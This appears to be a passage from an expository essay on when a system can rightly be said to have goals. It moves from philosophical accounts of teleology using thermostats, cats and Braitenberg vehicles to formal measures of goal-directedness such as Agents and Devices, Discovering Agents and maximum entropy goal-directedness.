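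A different reply is that the system contains a representation of its goal. The philosopher Frederick Adams argued in 1979 that feedback can come from this representation, so the target itself need not exist. In a thermostat, the position of the dial represents the chosen temperature even when the boiler is out of fuel. Tugby doubts that a device without a mind can represent anything except metaphorically. The dial still has a physical role, because turning it changes the temperature at which the heating stops. Systems that regulate without a set point have no such part for Adams to identify as the representation.

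Behaviour can fit several goals at once. A cat waiting for a mouse would also drink a bowl of cream placed beside it, so the fact that it would drink the cream does not show that it is waiting for cream. Tugby mentions a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep. If nobody comes, the crying alone does not determine whether he wanted milk, play or a cuddle.

A thermostat has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. While it keeps the hall at 20 degrees, it also keeps the metal strip in its sensor at 20 degrees and a bar of chocolate on the hall table solid. According to *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a control system controls what it senses. If a lamp warmed the thermostat, the strip would stay near 20 degrees while the hall grew cold. The household wants a warm hall, but the device regulates the strip's temperature. The two temperatures usually match because the installer put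 the thermostat in a sensible place.

Whether a mechanism has failed depends on the standard used to identify its goal. A thermostat whose sensor reads two degrees too low will hold a hall at 22 when set to 20. Its persistent behaviour implies a goal of 22, which it meets, while the dial implies a goal of 20, which it misses. Bedau similarly objects that purely behavioural accounts would assign the wrong goals to defective systems. Calling the thermostat faulty relies on what it is supposed to do, which its present behaviour does not establish.

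### A goal that comes from history

Larry Wright, in papers of the early 1970s and in *Teleological Explanations* (1976), argued that the missing element is why the behaviour occurs. In his account, a system does B for the sake of G if two conditions hold:

- B tends to bring about G.
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

He treated functions in the same way. The function of a thing is the effect that explains why the thing is there.

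A ball in a bowl meets the first condition but not the second. Rolling tends to bring it to the bottom, but it rolls because of gravity and the bowl's shape, and would do so whatever the result. The thermostat meets both conditions. Someone connected the sensor to the boiler because that arrangement tends to keep a house warm. For organisms, natural selection can take the designer's place. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, Ayala (1970) argued that selection is a mechanistic process that accounts for the existence of end-directed structures, and that teleological explanations in biology are therefore indispensable.

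Cats wait at mouse holes because waiting there has tended to get them mice, so a cat can have the goal of catching a mouse even when the hole is empty. A faulty thermostat also falls short of a clear standard, since its makers built it to hold the temperature on the dial.

Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that Wright's formula admits strange cases. In one, a scientist notices a leak in a hose that carries chlorine gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak continues because it releases gas, so by the formula, releasing gas is the leak's function. Later defenders of historical accounts usually avoid such cases by requiring selection among competing variants, which excludes the leak.

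Another objection is harder to answer. If a freak accident in a scrapyard produced a device identical to a household thermostat, and the device ended up controlling a heater, it would respond to every open door as the manufactured one does. But on Wright's account it would have no goal, because nothing put its parts together for what they do. This distinction doesn't help anyone predict the temperature, but we need the history to explain why thermostats exist or to tell whether this one is faulty.

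### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy went further than any of these accounts and attributed beliefs to thermostats. His thermostat could believe only that the room was too cold, too hot or all right, and its goal was that the room should be all right. McCarthy thought such descriptions legitimate when they give the same information about a machine as they would about a person, and useful when they help someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He accepted that people can understand a thermostat without them, but included it as a simple case for a theory of more complicated machines, much as mathematicians include 0 and 1 among the numbers although nobody needs arithmetic to count a single object.

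In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle rejected the idea that a thermostat has beliefs. He argued that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that denies these facts is false. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. A thermostat has no states like these, and on Searle's view any meaning in its states comes from the people who use it.

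Searle is right that a thermostat's three switch positions have hardly any of the features of human belief. McCarthy could accept this, since he attributed only three beliefs to the thermostat. He could not accept that these differ in kind from human beliefs, a claim Searle assumes more than he argues for.

Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that very little ties a thermostat's states to temperature. If someone replaced the temperature sensor with a float and the boiler with a valve, the same switch could regulate the water level in a tank. With other attachments, it could help steer a boat. The switch's internal state therefore amounts only to a "belief" that something is too high or too low.

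Dennett then imagined giving the device an eye that recognises shivering occupants, an ear that hears their complaints, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that a house in Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It might also order fuel and check the insulation. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job, such as regulating a water tank, without rebuilding it, because a tank has no shivering occupants and receives no oil deliveries. Its internal states therefore fit fewer and fewer surroundings. Dennett saw no point in this progression at which real representation suddenly begins.

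This gives a clear sense in which a thermostat's goal is poorer than a person's. It does not answer Searle, who had already argued that adding cameras and motors to a computer would only give it more signals it did not understand. Dennett's argument also concerns the device's present connections, but a manufacturer's intention could make a simple thermostat's states about temperature even if the same switch would work equally well on a tank.

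*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* emphasises another difference between people and thermostats. Engineered targets usually come from outside, while those of living things come from within. A driver sets a cruise control's target with a button, but a passenger can only ask the driver to slow down and hope that he does. The contrast is not absolute, because the experimenters who used light to make male mice court a ball were changing an animal's drive from outside.

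### McFarland's three kinds of system

In 1989, the biologist David McFarland distinguished three kinds of system, which helps separate several claims in this dispute. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour when it reaches the goal, but its surroundings largely determine how it gets there. In a goal-seeking system, such as McFarland's example of a marble in a bowl, forces bring the system to a particular state, although no part of it represents that state. A goal-directed system uses a representation of the goal to guide its behaviour.

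Ashby's homeostat counts as goal-achieving because its switches stop once the magnets are back within their limits. A bacterium that returns to its usual rate of tumbling is goal-seeking rather than goal-directed, because no molecule stores that rate. A thermostat with a dial is goal-directed if the dial setting counts as a representation of the goal.

The next table compares these classes with other accounts. In the feedback column, a mechanism must also have a separate supply of energy to qualify. The Nagel column uses his own reading of the independence requirement, which Bedau disputes.

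| System | McFarland's class | Feedback | Nagel | Wright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | goal-seeking | no goal | no goal | no goal |
| Adapting bacterium | goal-seeking | goal | goal | goal |
| Household thermostat | goal-directed | goal | goal | goal |
| Thermostat assembled by accident | goal-directed | goal | goal | no goal |

The parties agree about how all four systems move. They also agree that the marble has no controller, and that a physical setting in the thermostat affects when the boiler runs. Searle could accept all this and still deny that the setting represents anything to the thermostat. Wright's followers could still want to know how each of the two thermostats came to exist, even if they accept that both behave identically.

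McFarland also argued that much animal behaviour is not goal-directed in his strict sense, because an animal has to keep weighing the advantages and disadvantages of everything it could do. A bird that feeds in the open gains food but risks meeting a hawk, so it may do best to change activity as the balance shifts rather than hold to a fixed target. A thermostat has no such trade-off to make, so it can fit the strict definition better than the bird does.

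## Testing whether a goal attribution explains anything

People ascribe goals very easily, so a goal attribution needs a separate test of whether it helps anyone predict or understand the system. Philosophers can agree that a thermostat has a goal, for example, without getting any better at predicting tomorrow's temperature in the hall.

### How readily people see goals

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked 34 women to write down what had happened. Only one described moving shapes. The others described living things, nearly always people who fought, chased and hid from one another. Ratajska, Brown and Chabris repeated the study in 2020 and again found that viewers readily attributed intentions to the shapes. The tendency varies between people.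 When Ami Klin showed the film to adolescents and adults with autism or Asperger syndrome in 2000, they mentioned only about a quarter of the social elements in the plot.

Heider later wrote that he had planned the small triangle and the disc as lovers or friends and the large triangle as a bully, so the viewers were not simply inventing a story. The goals belonged to the people who moved the shapes between frames.

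In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle, until the infants lost interest. A control group saw the same jump with the barrier off to one side, out of the way. The researchers then removed the barrier and showed both groups the old jump and a new, straight approach. Infants who had seen the barrier in the way looked longer at the jump than at the straight approach, although the jump was familiar. The control group showed no such difference. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the first group had probably expected the small circle to take the shortest available route.

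In 1999 Gergely Csibra and colleagues found the same pattern at nine months but not at six. Later experiments with other displays also found it at about six months. In a related study in 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants preferred a shape that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. But in a replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, about half of the infants chose the helper, as they would by chance. The replication tested which shape infants like, so its result does not undermine the evidence that they expect efficient movement.

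Gergely's design also shows that a useful goal attribution can predict new behaviour. Once the barrier is removed, the goal of reaching the large circle predicts a straight path that the infants had never seen, whereas the description "it jumps" wrongly predicts another jump.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of small machines in *Vehicles* (1984). One of the simplest kinds has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.5. Suppose also that each wheel's speed equals the reading of the sensor connected to it if light speeds up the motors, and 1 minus that reading if light slows them.

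| Each sensor connects to | Light makes the motor | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the wheel on its own side | faster | 0.8 | 0.5 | turns right, away from the lamp |
| the opposite wheel | faster | 0.5 | 0.8 | turns left and charges at the lamp |
| the wheel on its own side | slower | 0.2 | 0.5 | turns left and slows as it nears the lamp |
| the opposite wheel | slower | 0.5 | 0.2 | turns right, then speeds up as it leaves |

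Braitenberg playfully described the vehicle that turns away as a coward and the one that charges as aggressive, although swapping two wires converts one into the other.

Braitenberg argued that inventing such a mechanism is much easier than inferring it from behaviour. The builder of a vehicle can watch what it does, including things they had not planned, but an observer who sees only the movements has to choose among many mechanisms that could produce them. He thought such observers tend to imagine something too complicated. An approach to a lamp, for example, could come from either of two wirings in the table, or from the single rotating photocell of Grey Walter's tortoise.

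Behaviour determines neither a machine's mechanism nor its goal. The description "it seeks light" fits all three machines, but this does not establish that light is their goal.

### One thermostat, three descriptions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagined an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out what the person prefers. They split the behaviour into two parts. A reward function *R* gives each action in each state a score, and a planner *p* turns the scores into a policy π, a rule that fixes an action for each state. A pair fits the behaviour if

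p(R) = π

For any reward function and any policy π, some planner returns π when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π.

Take again the room that gains a degree at each step with the heating on and loses one with it off. Three descriptions of its thermostat give the same behaviour:

| Description | Scores at 18 °C (on, off) | Choice | Scores at 22 °C (on, off) | Choice |
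|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent seeker of 20: picks the highest score | −1, −3 | on | −3, −1 | off |
| Perfectly incompetent avoider of 20: picks the lowest score | 1, 3 | on | 3, 1 | off |
| Fixed rule with no preference: ignores the scores | 0, 0 | on | 0, 0 | off |

The seeker's score is minus the distance from 20 after the next step, and the avoider's is the distance itself. The avoider gets every decision wrong. At exactly 20, heating on and heating off score the same, and all three descriptions can leave the heating off.

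More observation cannot separate these descriptions, because they predict the same behaviour in every state. Yet someone who wanted to help the thermostat get what it prefers would need to insulate the house for the seeker and open the windows for the avoider. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

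### Why the simplest description does not settle it

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Let *K* again be description length. Someone who has any fitting pair can compute the policy by applying *p* to *R*, which takes only a short extra program. Another short program turns the policy into the fixed rule with no preference. It follows that

K(fixed rule) ≤ K(p, R) + c

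for every fitting pair, where *c* is a small constant. No account with a real preference can be much shorter than the account with none.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish the seeker from the avoider. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it instead of maximising it leaves the behaviour unchanged and changes the length of the description by only a few bits. For the thermostat, the avoider's description may even be shorter, because "choose the setting with the lowest |T − 20|" has one fewer minus sign than the seeker's "choose the setting with the highest −|T − 20|".

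These results depend on the programming language, since one could be designed to give the seeker a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is considerably longer than the empty ones, because it has to include how far each bias distorts each choice. This conjecture hardly matters for a thermostat, whose sensible description is about as short as the empty ones.

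In their view, an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One could assume that a system usually does better than chance at getting what it prefers, which rules out the avoider. One could also assume that the thermostat's reward depends on the room's temperature, which rules out another odd description, in which the device simply likes to have its switch on below 20 and off above. Neither assumption comes from watching the thermostat. People who agree about one another's motives must share assumptions of this kind.

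Examining the device's internal workings may help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. If her decision procedure calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it exceeds one half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win. But an observer can interpret the procedure this way only if they know which part represents the cards and which represents Bob.

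### Agent or device

The remaining competitor is the fixed rule with no preference. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with goals directly. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it tries to achieve. Treating the two as equally likely at the start gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

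Here M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over many goals and levels of competence, and M_d is their probability averaged over many input-output rules.

They tried this on a triangle that moved through a grid containing four coloured balloons. When it went straight to one balloon, the agent hypothesis was about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis was over 200 million times as probable as the agent hypothesis. An inefficient system can still count as an agent. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the agent hypothesis was still far more probable, because simple reactions would hardly ever have led there.

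Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge". The rule "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" take about equally long to state. If both predict the switch perfectly, more observations cannot favour either one, and their relative odds still depend only on the observer's initial preference for short descriptions.

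The method does not fully solve the problem of the avoider. It treats all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first. When there are only two actions and one is always better, an agent that always errs is exactly as probable as one that never does, so the avoider of 20 degrees scores as well as the seeker.

### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

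In their example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If the cheese is instead on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has had time to learn this, it should head left. It should also head left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time.

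In symbols, the test looks for two ways the world could work, *m* and *m′*, such that

P(policy | do(m)) ≠ P(policy | do(m′))

where "do" means that an experimenter sets how the world works and the system has a chance to find out. The difference must also vanish when the action has no effect on anything, which excludes policies that change for unrelated reasons. A further step separates final goals from means. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse should stop caring about the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to the cheese.

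Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by replacing its heater with a cooler. An existing thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat fails. Designers who knew about the change would have wired it the other way round, so the thermostat passes if the process that created it is included in the system being tested. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. By the same standard, Ashby's homeostat should pass on its own, since it searches for a new arrangement when somebody reverses a connection.

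The test rules out the rock and the fixed rule, but not an incompetent avoider that adapts. When the heater becomes a cooler, a device that always picks the worst action for its own preference also reverses its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues can identify the goal correctly because their proof assumes that agents choose the best available action. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

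### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a score. They first work out what a system would do if it pursued a given goal with a given degree of competence and otherwise chose as randomly as possible. For one decision in state *s*, the probability of action *a* is

π_β(a | s) = e^(βU(s,a)) / Σ e^(βU(s,a′))

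where U(s,a) is the expected value of the action, and the sum covers all the available actions. At β = 0 the choice is random. Large positive values mean near-perfect pursuit of the goal, and negative values mean a tendency to choose the worst action. The score is the improvement over random guessing when β has its best-fitting value:

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a | s)] − ln(1/n)

Here *n* is the number of actions and *E* is the average over what the system really does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

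A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance, though they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it. In a windy grid beside a cliff, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and between about 17 and 21 when the goal covered two to four squares.

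### Where the measures disagree

The next table shows how the three measures apply to a thermostat and two variants. In the MEG column, the goal is a temperature near 20 degrees, and the values cover only the moments when one setting is better than the other.

| Device | Agent or device? | Adapts to a reversed heater? | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | nearly even | no, unless its designers are included | maximum |
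| Switch stuck at "on" | device, or nearly even | no | maximum in bitter cold, lower in mild weather |
| Thermostat that rewires itself when heating cools the room | agent gains, since one goal replaces several rules | yes | maximum |

The ordinary thermostat is therefore a borderline case, a failure or a perfect example, depending on the measure. The measures disagree because they use different evidence. MEG depends on how well the goal predicts the switch under the observed conditions, and an observer who knows the thermostat's setting can always predict the switch. The adaptation test depends on conditions that the thermostat may never encounter.

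The stuck switch shows that testing only in ordinary conditions can mislead. If the room never gets above 20 in winter, the stuck switch and the working thermostat do the same thing and get the same score. They differ in spring, when the room gets warmer than 20 and only the thermostat turns the heating off. Letting the observer choose the goal makes the test even less reliable, because the stuck switch gets the maximum score in any weather for the goal of making the room as hot as possible.

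MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the adaptation test, show that it too has a weakness, because its result depends on how someone draws the causal model. In the mouse example, the test finds an agent only if the model labels certain variables as "mechanisms", although the mouse behaves the same way with or without those labels.

### Revisions and objections since 2024

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) stay close to Orseau's idea. They generate policies by a more goal-directed method and a less goal-directed one, and divide a policy's probability under the first by its probability under the second.

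A larger change came in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which separates how hard a system tries from what it is able to do. If *A* is the system's average performance, *B* is the performance of random behaviour and *C* is what the system would achieve by making full use of its abilities, the score is

GD = (A − B)/(C − B)

Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time and would do so half the time by chance. If it can always smell where the cheese is, it has gained 0.3 over chance out of a possible 0.5, so it scores 0.6. If its sense of smell is right only 80 per cent of the time, it has done as well as it can and scores 1. A thermostat that keeps the boiler on also scores 1, even if the boiler is too weak for a cold night. A mouse that always flees cheese it could have reached scores −1, so the score distinguishes avoiding a task from failing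 at it. To calculate the score, someone must first specify the task and measure the abilities.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no measure can avoid choices like these. An observer has to decide where the system ends, which variables could count as causes of its actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could pass for a device with that goal. Their argument is informal, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

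Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They put MacDermott's mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will reach whatever it does. MEG is zero in both cases, which seems right because the mouse cannot affect the goal, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score. Their question about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer, because a mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese or merely to stop being hungry, and each of these goals can be divided further.

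These objections show that a score means little until someone names the variables and the candidate goals, but once they have, the score can be right or wrong. The same is true of causal specificity, which depends on which variations someone counts. An observer who says that a mouse wants any cheese, and not this particular piece, can test the claim by swapping the pieces and seeing whether the mouse pursues the replacement.

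Others use graded scales instead of formulas. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari. It starts at purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal, then moves to goals that are easily redirected, and then to goals that stay stable within one context. A thermostat fits this scale badly because it only reacts, yet it can keep the same setting for years.

### When a goal attribution earns its place

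The most useful standard combines parts of all these measures. A goal attribution explains something when it predicts what a system will do under new conditions, and does so more briefly than a description of the mechanism. The conditions have to be new because some goal will fit any past behaviour. Brevity matters because a complete description of the mechanism would also give the right predictions, if anyone had it and could work through it. A theorem guarantees that an observer can interpret a regulator as believing that its goal is met, but this alone does not meet the standard.

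Suppose someone has watched a hall through November and wants to predict its temperature in January, after a lodger who leaves windows open has moved in. Knowing that the thermostat keeps the hall near 20°C is enough, as long as the boiler can cope. Predicting the temperature from the mechanism would take much more work, because it requires the boiler's power, the heat lost through the walls and the weather. Knowing the goal saves no work in predicting when the boiler will fire, because that requires details of the house and the weather anyway. If a lamp warms the sensor or an installer reverses the heater, a prediction based on the goal will be wrong, while one based on the mechanism will still be right.

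Goal attributions are easier to judge in other systems. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain its curved path, as Orseau and colleagues note, while Newton's laws predict both the path and the landing. They contrast the stone with a neural network that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the position on the board, and its mechanism is a huge list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win" is very short and lets an opponent anticipate its play in new positions.

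Braitenberg's charging vehicle lies between these two. Someone who has seen inside it can describe it as two crossed wires, which is as brief as naming a goal and also predicts that the vehicle will hit the lamp at speed. Someone who has seen only its path can still use "it seeks light" to predict that it will follow the lamp to another corner of the room. If there are two lamps, that description doesn't predict which one the vehicle will reach, but the wiring and starting position do.
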